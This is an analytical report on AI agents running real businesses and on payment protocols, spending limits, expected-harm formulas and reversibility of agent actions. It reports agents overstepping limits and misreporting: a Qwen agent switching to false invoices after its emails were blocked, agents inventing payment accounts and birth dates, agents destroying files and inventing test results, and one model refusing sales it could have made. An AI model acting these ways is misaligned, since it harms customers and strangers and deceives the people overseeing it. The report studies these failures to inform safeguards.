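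Jarvis's refusal shows that an agent with access to a second route doesn't always take it. Shapira and colleagues were also surprised by how seldom their agents acted on their own initiative. Even an agent told to work autonomously usually asked its owner for detailed guidance. The meltdown results may differ because Jha and colleagues gave their agents a specific task and nobody to consult.

### Prices, purchases and promises in an office shop

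Business trials are closer to agent commerce, because one agent has to buy stock, set prices and deal with customers. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent could search the web, keep notes, message customers and change prices. Its emails went only to Andon Labs, which restocked the shop and posed as the wholesaler.

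The agent lost money. An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and others asked for them too. The agent quoted prices without checking its costs, then bought a lot of cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest drop in the shop's value. The original mistake was promising customers those prices, but it led to a loss only because the agent then bought the cubes. Checking whether the shop could afford the cubes would not have caught the mistake. For a time, the agent also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

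Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes much better results than in the first phase, with few loss-making weeks by the end. The second phase used newer versions of Claude and gave the agent more tools, including a customer database, a browser and a display of what each item had cost. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. The agent still could not pay for purchases without going through a human.

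Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, partly to stop the shopkeeper from giving so much away. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so the shopkeeper may have shifted much of its generosity to these. Anthropic reported the number of these concessions but not their total value, so it isn't clear whether the shop gave away less overall. The chief executive ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it denied.

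Both agents were also ready to agree in advance on a fixed price for 400 pounds of onions to be bought in January. The contract was worth only $260, but a 1958 US law bans onion futures, and an employee had to tell them. When another employee reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire that employee as a security officer, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage. A check on the shop's spending would not have caught either problem until somebody had made a commitment.

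Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the vending business had improved so much that he didn't think humans could do much better. He is an interested party, and Andon Labs' larger businesses have done worse. Its San Francisco store was losing money in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### A café with eggs and no stove

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm and put Mona, an agent running Google's Gemini, in charge of hiring and supplies. Humans made and served the food. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity, internet access and permits for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. On some days it ordered bread too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

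Mona's purchasing mistakes mostly affected the rest of the café through other people's work. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff explained that they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. The staff caught the problem before anyone was hurt, partly because a person had to carry out the next step. When fresh tomatoes spoiled, Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for fresh sandwiches.

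Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the cost of running the model matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

### From blocked emails to false invoices

The clearest example of an agent changing its type of action after an obstacle comes from Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). The company gave each of seven models $300 and a computer, told them to make as much money as possible, and let them run for 72 hours. An agent using Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then switched to sending invoices through Stripe, a payments company, and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs says it voided the invoices immediately.

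The $300 budget limited what the Qwen agent could spend, but the agent could still demand 40 times as much from other people. Removing its email access did not stop it from bothering them, because it could still send invoices, which also reach strangers' inboxes. Nobody had told the agent to send false invoices, but an open-ended instruction to make money is much more likely to lead to this than an order for packaging. This was also only one of seven agents, most of which were idle the majority of the time.

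In an earlier trial, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent had a narrower starting point because it took over an existing phone app. It gained five users in 24 hours but no new revenue, and its cash fell from $350 to $250.50.

On November 30, 2026, Andon Labs began a more controlled trial with three current models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. Each model started five businesses, each with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a browser, email and a way to take payments. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a same-day funeral programme business that made two sales and lost $503.

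In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that when a sign-up form asked for a date of birth, Gemini twice invented one, while Claude refused to enter a false one. Gemini also promised customers things it did not yet have. GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business and asked for human help 21 times. So newer models can respond very differently to the same kind of obstacle, and greater capability does not always lead to more workarounds.

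Caution also lost sales. Astra had the smallest average loss, $89 per business, but it sold nothing and turned away customers it could have served. Claude made 11 of the 12 sales and lost an average of $203. The ranking measured only profit, so it did not penalize Astra for turning people away, and it penalized Gemini for a broken promise only if that cost money within 77 hours.

| Trial | Money result | Source |
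|---|---|---|
| Office shop, first phase, about a month | Lost money | Anthropic |
| Office shops, second phase | Mostly profitable weeks by the end | Anthropic |
| Stockholm café, first month or so | $5,700 in sales; more than $16,000 of a $21,000 budget spent | Landymore |
| Seven businesses, 72 hours | No revenue; about $360 spent on transactions and $2,800 on running the models | Bottleneck Labs |
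| Fifteen businesses, 77 hours | $825.91 in revenue; $2,742 lost, not counting computing costs | Faisal |

Agents look far more successful in simulated businesses than in real ones. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra finished a simulated year of running a vending machine with an average of $15,514.70. The model's successor sold nothing in the real trial, where it had to invent a business and find customers within about three days. A high score in the simulation is poor evidence that an agent can safely handle real suppliers and customers. The two tasks differ, though, so the gap in results doesn't measure how unrealistic the simulation is.

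### Would fewer tools have helped?

These experiments show that agents sometimes switch to another type of action without anyone asking them to. None of the experiments varied the number of tools while keeping the model and task the same, which is needed to tell whether having more tools itself causes more harm.

Jha and colleagues held the model and task fixed but changed the whole framework. When GPT-5 had to summarise a local file that did not exist, it contacted somebody, or prepared to, in 15 of 18 runs with HAL, five with Claw Code, and one each with Codex and Magentic-One. The frameworks' tools may explain only part of this difference, because the frameworks also differ in their instructions and in how they organise the work.

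The second phase of Project Vend had more tools and better results, but Anthropic also changed the model and the instructions, so the tools may not explain the improvement. The business-software tests described earlier hint that a wider range of actions makes agents behave worse, since command-line agents attempted more unrequested changes than agents with a fixed catalogue of tools. But the counts were small, and the two groups differed both in how they accessed the software and in what they could do there.

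The number of tools may be the wrong thing to measure. Ash had a command line that could wipe its mail software but no narrow tool for deleting a single email, and adding one might have prevented the damage. A fair test would give the same model the same task and the same error, add narrow tools in some runs and a general-purpose tool in others, and count every change the model made outside the task.

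## Why do separate limits on payments, contracts and code fail to bound the total harm?

A firm can restrict its agents before it knows whether extra tools make them more dangerous. An obvious way is to limit each kind of action separately, for example by capping payments, capping contract values and testing every code change. Payment limits are the most developed of these because several companies have published protocols for agents that make payments.

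Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. In April 2026 it released version 0.2, which lets an agent complete a purchase while its user is away, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. The FIDO Alliance (2026) plans to draw on AP2 and a contribution from Mastercard to develop shared standards for agent payments.

### How a payment mandate works in AP2

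A mandate is a signed record of what an agent may buy or pay for, and within what limits. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two types. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate, which covers the goods, and the payment companies check the Payment Mandate, which covers the money. Either type can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has not yet found, while a closed mandate authorises one finished checkout.

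AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample purchase of limited-edition trainers for $199. The open mandates name the product, one shop and a maximum of $200, and they expire after an hour. The purchase takes six steps:

1. The agent turns the user's request into an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen that no language model controls, shows both mandates to the user and signs them once the user approves, for instance with a fingerprint. The mandates include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
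3. The user leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a record of the items and prices.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for this checkout and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the shop's signed record, which is a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the cart.
5. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment against the user's limits and issues a payment token for this checkout.
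6. The shop checks the goods against the user's limits, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. Both return signed receipts.

A user who stays until the end sees the finished cart and approves the closed mandates directly.

AP2 requires every check to run in ordinary, predictable code instead of relying on the agent to check itself, even at companies that use language models elsewhere. These checks resemble a broker's pre-trade controls. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop malicious text from misleading an agent, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker.

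*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known alternatives. In OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), the merchant keeps the official record of the checkout, and the agent pays with a token that works for only one merchant and one checkout session, has a maximum amount, and expires at a set time. Coinbase's x402 builds payment into web requests. A server replies to a request with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached, usually in a stablecoin (a digital token meant to hold a steady value).

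### What a valid mandate proves

A valid mandate is good evidence that the user, or an agent acting within the user's signed limits, authorised a payment. In a dispute, the parties can compare the limits, the cart and the receipts instead of arguing about what someone typed into a chat. AP2's documentation also presents signed intent as the protection against an agent that misunderstands its user and buys the wrong thing. Signed intent prevents such a purchase only if the limits rule it out or the user notices the mistake on the approval screen.

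The agent drafts those limits from information that nobody has signed. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a test of AP2 published in January, found that the protocol enforces cryptographic correctness but found no guarantee that the information behind a mandate is trustworthy. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about version 0.2, whose signatures protect a transaction only after signing. Catalogue entries, search results and messages from other agents all shape the mandate before then. Both papers are about deliberate manipulation, but an honest supplier can also mislead an agent by changing a catalogue entry.

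A mandate can also fail to control how often the agent pays. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study from eBay, simulated agents that retry requests or run several at once. A verifier that checked only signatures and expiry times accepted every repeated use of a valid mandate. Adding a record of used mandates blocked all the repeats. The study tested an earlier version of AP2. Version 0.2 forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate until it receives a rejection, but payment companies can choose whether to reject overlapping mandates. Protection against double payment therefore still depends partly on the agent's software.

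Jiang and colleagues looked for problems that appear only when several valid steps combine. They modelled x402, ACP, AP2 and a fourth protocol in Tamarin, a program that searches for sequences of events that break a stated rule. They allowed the agent to choose the wrong service, alter details or repeat requests, whether because of an attack or a reasoning error. Their 86 test cases included 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies, in which every party can follow the protocol correctly while the overall result departs from what the user authorised. A formal inconsistency does not mean that a theft occurred, and the researchers confirmed only ten representative findings with working code or equivalent evidence. Still, the results show that checks on individual steps can fail to keep the overall result within what the user authorised, even when only payments are involved.

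The payment system may also enforce less than the mandate states. A card issuer can check the merchant, amount and expiry of a limited token before money moves. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) explains that on a blockchain, the program that runs a stablecoin checks only what the wallet signed. In x402's usual form, the wallet signs the recipient, the amount and a time window, but not the order. Of 26,653 stablecoin payments sampled on Coinbase's Base network, 98.7% used a type of authorisation that anyone holding the signature could submit. The holder could not redirect the money or increase the amount, but a merchant with two orders at the same price may be unable to tell from the blockchain which one the customer paid for.

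A purchase can be authorised and correctly paid for and still be a bad idea. In *RAILS*, de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026) describe a travel agent program that books non-refundable flights for the wrong week. The user has authorised it to book, the payment is valid and the airline provides the flight it sold. They propose their own system for judging whether an agent did its job, so they have a reason to stress what existing protocols leave out. They are still right to distinguish being allowed to act from acting well, and the distinction applies equally to people with company cards.

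### The box order under a mandate

AP2 could have prevented the packaging agent's mistake, depending on how the manager used it. If the manager had stayed to approve the finished cart, the screen would have shown $40,000 instead of the expected $4,000. If the manager had signed an open mandate with a maximum of $4,000 and left, the credential provider would have refused the payment.

But suppose the manager named the product, set the quantity to 1,000 and allowed spending of up to $50,000 to avoid interruptions. AP2 matches products by an identification number. If the supplier kept the same number when it switched from boxes to cases, an order for 1,000 cases would satisfy the mandate. The manager would have authorised the wrong order even though every signature was valid.

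AP2 also has a budget limit, but it counts only the payments made under one reusable mandate. A second mandate, for the storage lease, would start from zero unless the bank or wallet kept its own running total. The cancelled maintenance contract and the code change involve no checkout, so the agent would not have to present a mandate for either.

According to the documentation, its constraints ensure that the worst-case impacts are "strictly bounded" even if an agent chooses badly. That is reasonable for the price of one purchase but too strong for the consequences, since a $40,000 delivery can block a stockroom and lead to further decisions that no payment company will see.

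The analyses cover AP2's design more than its use in practice. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment to test in 2026, so they built their own. We do not yet know how often real users will set loose limits.

### The same mistake under four limits

Suppose the firm has a separate limit for each kind of action. The agent may make payments of up to $10,000 each and sign contracts worth up to $20,000 each. Its code changes must pass automated tests, and it may cancel suppliers. These limits are invented, like the rest of the example, but none is obviously careless.

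| Action | What the check examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for 1,000 cases | Four instalments of $10,000, each within the payment limit | Pass |
| Sign the storage lease | $18,000 over 12 months, within the contract limit | Pass |
| Cancel the maintenance contract | Whether the agent may cancel suppliers | Pass |
| Lower the reorder level | Whether the software still runs and orders stock below the new level | Pass |

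The agent has committed the firm to $58,000, but the largest sum any of the four checks considered was $18,000. None of them put a dollar figure on the harm to the other department or to the 300 products.

The $40,000 box order is also legally a contract, at twice the contract limit. It passes because the firm applies that limit in its electronic signing service, and the agent placed the order on a website. The firm sets its limits by the route an action takes, but an agent can make the same commitment by more than one route.

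Cutting the payment limit to $5,000 would stop these instalments, but the supplier might then offer eight instalments of $5,000, a normal courtesy to a customer with a low card limit. The lower limit would also block some sensible purchases.

The example shows that a firm can enforce all four of its limits perfectly and still have no limit on the total harm. It was arranged so that everything passes, and it doesn't show how common such gaps are. Many firms require approval for the full value of every order, which would catch the mistake at once.

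### Why the limits don't add up

Separate limits can produce a total under certain conditions. If an agent can make at most n₁ payments of size L₁ and sign at most n₂ contracts of size L₂, the firm's commitments cannot exceed:

n₁ × L₁ + n₂ × L₂

The firm in the example has limited the size of each payment and contract but not the number of either, so the total has no maximum. If it allowed only ten payments of $10,000 and three contracts of $20,000, the maximum would be $160,000. Without such a limit, many small actions can add up to a large loss, as they did at Knight Capital.

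The same problem arises with probabilities. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) includes a simulation in which a firm accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance of an irreversible catastrophe in each customer session. With a million sessions a year, that limit would allow 1,000 catastrophes, even though it might look strict to someone approving a single session.

Adding up the limits also fails to bound the total harm when some kind of action has no size limit. The firm's rule on cancellations is a simple yes or no, so it treats a coffee supplier the same as the only firm that can repair a production line. The automated tests don't limit the size of the harm either. They can show that the software does what the new setting requires, but they can't detect a bad setting unless someone anticipated it. An email that promises a customer a discount may not be checked at all.

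Missing limits matter more because a blocked agent may switch to another kind of action, like the agent that turned to false invoices after its emails were blocked. If the new action is less restricted, tightening a limit could increase the harm. A person designing a limit may overlook this by assuming that the agent won't replace a refused action. The experiments described earlier did not measure whether tighter limits have this effect.

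Finally, two actions can each be harmless alone but harmful together. A firm can safely delete an old backup while the original data exist, and it can recover from deleting the original data while it has the backup. If the agent deletes both, the data are gone. Similarly, a factory that buys a part from two suppliers can cancel either contract, but cancelling both stops production.

A rule that applies to each action in isolation can't properly handle pairs such as deleting a backup and deleting the data. If it allows each deletion, it allows both, and if it forbids either, it blocks something the firm may need to do. The check has to take into account what the agent has already done, or at least the current state of the systems. This is hard when the backup belongs to one department and the data to another. There are also many combinations to consider, since an agent with 100 permitted actions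 has 4,950 possible pairs, before counting longer sequences.

### A formula for expected harm

Nagaraj and Lee, two researchers in the US Federal Reserve System writing in their own names, try to put an agent's total risk into mathematical form. Their monograph is preliminary. It starts with a formula that banks use for loans, in which the expected loss is the chance that the borrower defaults, times the share of the debt the bank would lose, times the amount owed. For an agent, this becomes:

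expected harm = probability of harmful action × severity × reach

Reach is how much the action can affect, such as the number of records, accounts or dollars. Severity depends on the size of the harm and on how much of it the firm can repair. If the firm has an 80% chance of detecting a harmful action in time, and then a 50% chance of repairing the harm, Nagaraj and Lee would put recoverability at 40% and reduce the severity by that share.

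The probability depends on how long the agent works without review. If each step has a chance h of being harmful, the chance that one step goes well is 1 − h, and the chance that all T steps go well is (1 − h)^T. The probability of at least one harmful action is therefore:

1 − (1 − h)^T

With h = 0.001, or one harmful step in a thousand, this comes to 9.5% over 100 steps and 18.1% over 200.

When h is small, doubling the number of steps almost doubles the probability but never more than doubles it, so Nagaraj and Lee are wrong to write that it rises "super-linearly", meaning more than proportionally. If the probability over T steps is p, the probability over 2T steps is 2p − p², which is less than 2p unless p is zero, because runs that go wrong in both halves are counted only once. For example, if p is 9.5%, the probability over 2T steps is slightly below 19.0%.

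The error only slightly weakens the argument, since a longer run without review is still riskier. The description could even be right for agents whose mistakes lead to more mistakes. The packaging agent had little reason to rent storage until it ordered too many boxes, so its chance of a further harmful step rose after the first. But the formula gives every step the same chance of harm, so it leaves out the way one mistake can make another more likely.

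The formula also gives only the probability of at least one harmful action, not the number of harmful actions. Over 5,000 steps with h = 0.001, that probability is 99.3% and the average number of harmful actions is five. Over 10,000 steps, the probability barely rises, but the average doubles to ten. For long runs, the formula therefore needs a severity figure that covers the whole run. Otherwise, it leaves out the harm that builds up from many small actions.

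### When the factors rise together

A firm that estimates the three factors separately and multiplies their averages will get a result that is too low if the factors tend to be high at the same time.

In an invented example, half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 2% chance of a harmful action that would lose the full $1,000 within its reach. The other half are hard, with a 10% chance of losing $9,000. The expected loss is $20 on an easy task and $900 on a hard one, an average of $460. Multiplying the average probability of 6% by the average reach of $5,000 gives only $300, because it ignores that the agent is more likely to fail on the tasks where it can lose more.

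Nagaraj and Lee tested this by simulating 500,000 sessions with customer service agents. Each session had 12 steps at which the agent could do harm. In 3% of sessions, an attack affected all three factors at once. It raised the chance of a harmful financial action from 0.4% to 18% per step, so the chance of at least one in 12 steps rose from about 5% to 91%. It also reduced recoverability from 85% to 25% and increased reach to 2.5 times its normal level.

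| Financial loss per session | Amount |
|---|---|
| Estimate from multiplying the averages | $838 |
| Actual average in the simulation | $1,775 |
| Loss exceeded in one session in 1,000 | $373,084 |

The simple estimate was less than half the true average, and even the true average was a poor indicator of how bad the worst sessions were. Attacks caused 98% of the costliest 1% of sessions. Nagaraj and Lee chose the numbers for illustration, so the gap does not show how far off a real firm's estimate would be.

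An attack can cause failures in payments, contracts and code together, and so can an honest misunderstanding. This is a particular problem for separate limits. A firm might estimate that 1% of its agent's tasks include a bad payment and 1% include a bad contract. If the two were independent, both would happen in one task in 10,000, and the firm could reasonably prepare for one at a time. If the same misreading causes both, they could occur together in nearly one task in 100.

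The probability and size of errors can also move in opposite directions. If people check every large payment, errors may become rarer as the amounts grow, and multiplying the averages would then overstate the harm. A firm needs to record probability and size together to know which case it is in.

### Why no single reserve covers every harm

Banks hold capital, which is their own money, to absorb unexpectedly large losses. The same pool of capital can cover a bad mortgage, a failed business loan or a trading error, because all of these losses are in money. Nagaraj and Lee argue that no equivalent exists for agents.

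The first obstacle is that the harms have no common unit. In one session, an agent might send money to the wrong account, expose customer records and break a regulation. To hold one reserve against all three, the firm would have to decide how many dollars a customer record is worth and how many records equal a breach of the law. Nagaraj and Lee contend that no such exchange rate is defensible, and that choosing one only obscures the value judgement behind it.

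This may go too far, since firms already put prices on data leaks based on insurance and regulatory fines. But those prices mostly reflect what a leak costs the firm. A firm can use a reserve to pay the fine and the lawyers, but not to make the records private again.

Agent safeguards are also less interchangeable than money. A bank can use a spare dollar to cover any loss, but a firm cannot use a reviewer's spare hour to restore a file that it never backed up. The amount of harm that each unit of a safeguard removes also varies. In the simulation, extra human review at first reduced the loss at the threshold of the worst 1% of sessions by about $4,056 per unit, but by only about $589 when review was already extensive. Some harms cannot be repaired with any amount of money, so a reserve is of little use against them.

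Nagaraj and Lee therefore replace the single reserve with a set of acceptable combinations of safeguards. A combination is acceptable if it keeps financial loss, data exposure and legal breaches within separate limits, and the chance of an irreversible catastrophe below a fixed level. The finance department might be responsible for the first limit, the head of security for the second and the compliance department for the third. Only a firm-wide committee could decide to accept more of one harm in return for less of another.

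These limits differ from separate limits on payments, contracts and code because they apply to kinds of harm rather than kinds of action. The box order and the lease would both count towards the same financial limit, whichever system the agent used. The code change would count too if someone could estimate what it would cost. That estimate is hard to make before the agent acts, and Nagaraj and Lee leave measuring real agents' risks as an open problem.

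### Would a total budget be good enough?

A firm may not need an exact common unit. It could give each task a total budget in dollars, counting both payments and promises to pay, and assign rough values to everything else. For this mistake, a $5,000 budget for the packaging task would have worked better than all four careful limits, because it would have blocked the $40,000 order and prevented the later steps.

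The firm in the example already had a budget system, but it covered a whole department, so it had room for a $40,000 error. The system also counted the cancelled maintenance contract as a saving, which the agent could then spend. A budget for the single task, with no credit for savings, would have avoided both problems.

Even a well-designed budget is a poor measure of harm when an action costs nothing. The firm could charge the agent a notional $500 for risk on each code change, but the charge would be the same whether the change affected one product or 300. If lowering the reorder level lost the firm an average of $200 in sales on each of 300 products, the damage would be $60,000, more than all the new spending. To set the right charge, someone would have to notice that the products share a setting, and they could then reject the change instead.

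A budget also allows an action that should be prohibited if the cost assigned to it fits within the budget. Suppose the firm values the exposure of its customer list at $50,000 and gives a large purchasing task a budget of $80,000. The agent could then expose the list and stay within its budget. Valuing the exposure at $500,000 would fix this case, but the firm would have to keep every budget below that figure. Nagaraj and Lee argue for keeping such actions outside the calculation, so that no saving elsewhere can offset them.

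## What can be undone afterwards, and who bears the loss?

If no limit stops a mistaken action, the principal can still try to reverse it or make somebody else pay for it. How well either works depends on the type of action.

| Action | How to reverse it | Usual time | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfilled share order | Cancel it | Well under a second | The trader alone |
| Completed share trade | Ask the exchange to break it, or trade the other way | Minutes to hours | The exchange, or a new buyer or seller |
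| Card payment | Get a refund, or dispute the charge (a chargeback) | Days to months | The merchant or the card issuer |
| Bank transfer | Ask the bank to reverse or recall it | Days, if it works | The banks, and often the recipient |
| Stablecoin payment | Ask for the money back | No set time | The recipient |
| Signed contract | Use an exit clause, negotiate or sue | Days to years | The other party or a court |
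| Deployed code | Reinstall the previous version | Minutes to hours | The firm's own engineers |
| Deleted data | Restore a backup | Minutes to days | Whoever holds the backup |
| Sent message | Send a correction | No full reversal | Nobody, once the recipient has read it |

Several of these remedies are meant for errors in carrying out a transaction and help much less when the transaction itself was a bad idea. US exchanges cancel trades whose prices were far from the market, normally only if a firm asks within 30 minutes. They don't cancel a trade just because an algorithm bought ten times too many shares. After Knight Capital's error, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved by at least 30%.

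The sender of an ordinary electronic transfer between US banks, or the sender's bank, can reverse it within five banking days if it was a duplicate, was for the wrong amount or went to the wrong account, but not because the buyer no longer wants the goods. A wire transfer is harder to recover, because once the recipient's bank has accepted the money, a reversal generally needs that bank's consent. The company that issues a stablecoin can sometimes freeze tokens, but usually does so for police or courts.

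### Compensating actions

When a firm can't erase an action, it can offset it with a later one, called a compensating action. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem of Princeton University proposed a formal version, the saga, for long-running database work in 1987. A saga splits a job into steps, and a developer writes a compensating step for each in advance. A travel program might book a flight, then a hotel, then a car. If no car is available, the program cancels the hotel and then the flight.

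Cancelling an agent's bookings doesn't restore the earlier state of the world. Other people and programs can act on each step as soon as it finishes, so another traveller may have gone elsewhere because the hotel looked full. The airline may also keep a fee.

If the supplier takes back the 900 unwanted cases for a 15% fee and the storage company ends the lease in return for three months' rent, the fee and the rent remain as losses from the packaging agent's mistake.

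| What the agent did | Compensating action | Fee | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered the reorder level | Restore the old level | None | $60,000 of lost sales |
| Cancelled the maintenance contract | Sign it again | None, if the terms are the same | Any breakdown in the meantime |
| Signed the lease | Pay to leave early | $4,500 | Staff time |
| Ordered 900 cases too many | Return them | $5,400 | The cost of transport |

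The firm pays $9,900 to get out of $54,000 of unwanted commitments, but it can't recover the sales it lost while products were out of stock. The budget system approved the lease payments only because the agent had cancelled the maintenance contract, so the firm may have to stop those payments before it can fund maintenance again. A manager who reversed only the box order would get most of the $36,000 back but still have an empty warehouse, unmaintained machines and a faulty setting.

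A saga relies on a compensating action for each step, so its developer has to know the steps beforehand. Engineers can prepare a refund for each payment a narrow tool makes, but they can't prepare a remedy for everything an agent might do in a signed-in browser. Somebody has to reconstruct what the agent did and work out a remedy afterwards.

### Why agents' file damage often stayed permanent

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, first released in April 2026) shows how often deleted data can't be restored, even though it should be among the easier things to recover because files are easy to copy. The study covers 290 public reports of coding agents misusing file access between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers excluded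 duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action.

Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 pointed out a flaw without showing any effect. The figures on harm come from the 207 reports in the first two groups. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work.

The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the reports that describe its reaction. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. An agent that hasn't noticed damage has no reason to repair it. Users, however, noticed at once in 83% of the reports that record when they found out.

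Among reports with a known outcome, 40% describe harm that nobody could fully repair, including 23% in which the user lost everything affected. In another 29%, the harm took substantial effort to fix, and in 31% it was easy to fix. Backups don't help with a leaked password, and some users had no backup at all. Others had not yet saved their latest work in Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. Git tracks only selected files within a project, and 42% of the reports involved harm outside the project. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

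Like the incident collections, these reports leave out most mistakes that somebody quickly fixed, so the 40% and 68% figures are probably both too high. The reports' explanations of why recovery failed are more reliable than these rates.

Zhong and colleagues also built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents detected and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes seemed to the agent to be part of the job, but the user could still reject them. The system covers only files, so it can't hold back a payment or recall an email.

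### A theorem about irreversible harm

Nagaraj and Lee claim to prove that detection and rollback cannot reduce irreversible harm. In their model, review catches harmful actions, reversibility repairs the damage, and prevention makes such actions impossible, for instance by withholding a permission. The model splits financial harm into a recoverable part, which enough review or reversibility can reduce towards zero, and a catastrophic part, which only prevention can reduce.

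They measure risk by the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions. Suppose a catastrophe costs at least θ and occurs in a share p of sessions. Without prevention, however much a firm spends on the other two controls, that average cannot fall below:

θ × min(1, p ÷ 0.01)

In the paper's example, a catastrophe costs at least $50,000 (θ) and occurs in about 0.59% of sessions (p). Catastrophes could then make up 59% of the worst 1% of sessions, so the average loss in that group is at least about $30,000, twelve times the firm's limit of $2,500. The simulated average is higher, about $148,000, because many catastrophes cost more than the minimum.

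The proof takes only a few lines because most of the result follows from one assumption, that the catastrophic part of the harm does not depend on review or reversibility. This is true by definition for reversibility, but for review it is a claim about a particular system, that no reviewer can intercept the action before it takes effect.

Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this, noting that the bound shrinks to 1 − q of its original size if review blocks a catastrophic action with probability q. Their earlier simulation doesn't make the assumption. In it, review stopped 90% of the harmful actions it examined, and more review made catastrophes rarer, while more reversibility had no effect on them. But reviewers could not examine everything, so about 660 catastrophes per million sessions still got through.

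With the $148,000 figure, review would need to block at least 98.3% of catastrophes to bring the average under $2,500, assuming it misses large and small ones equally often. That is demanding, but perhaps achievable for a rare action that always looks the same. All these numbers are illustrative.

### When a delay changes the result

A delay or an approval step makes the assumption false if it comes between the agent's request and the irreversible effect, and the agent has no other way to cause that effect. With a delay, somebody must also notice the problem before it ends. Railway's 48-hour delay now meets these conditions for deleted storage. PocketOS had no chance to react in nine seconds, but its staff knew about the loss well within two days. Most users in the file study noticed the harm immediately, so even an hour's delay might have saved a lot of their data.

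Delays work less well for other actions. A share price can move while an order waits, and a supplier may withdraw an offer. A delay also doesn't help catch a mistake that looks normal. The box order, for example, could have waited two days without anyone looking at it.

Part of the dispute is over what "prevention" means. Nagaraj and Lee count it as prevention when a firm routes irreversible actions through a separate path that has its own authorisation and that the agent doesn't control. Many firms would call that an approval step. If approval before the action counts as prevention, the theorem shows only that nobody can repair irreversible harm afterwards, which is true but unsurprising.

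### When an agent's contract binds its principal

A party usually needs a legal ground to reverse a contract without the other party's agreement. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. Under the Act, a contract is not invalid merely because the parties made it electronically. If a firm programs a computer to buy goods when stock runs low, the computer's order counts as the firm's own.

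Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that section 14 goes further by letting two programs form a contract without any person reviewing it. The packaging agent's order would therefore probably bind the firm, even though the manager never saw it.

The Act treats the software as a tool, so the rules for an employee who exceeds their authority apply at most by analogy. They still suggest that if the supplier had seen a mandate with a $4,000 maximum and accepted a $40,000 order anyway, it could hardly claim it believed the agent had permission. The firm's argument would be much weaker if the supplier had not known about the limit.

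### The error rule in section 10

Section 10 of the Act is narrowly worded and lets people undo only some electronic errors. It protects an individual who makes an error "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person" (New Jersey Statutes) if that program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. A typical case is a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a website with no confirmation page.

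To undo a mistaken purchase, the shopper must promptly report the error and follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods. Colorado's version (*Colo. Rev. Stat. § 24-71.3-110*) also requires that the shopper has not used or benefited from the goods. A seller can't remove this right through its terms and conditions (Maine Legislature, *Effect of change or error*).

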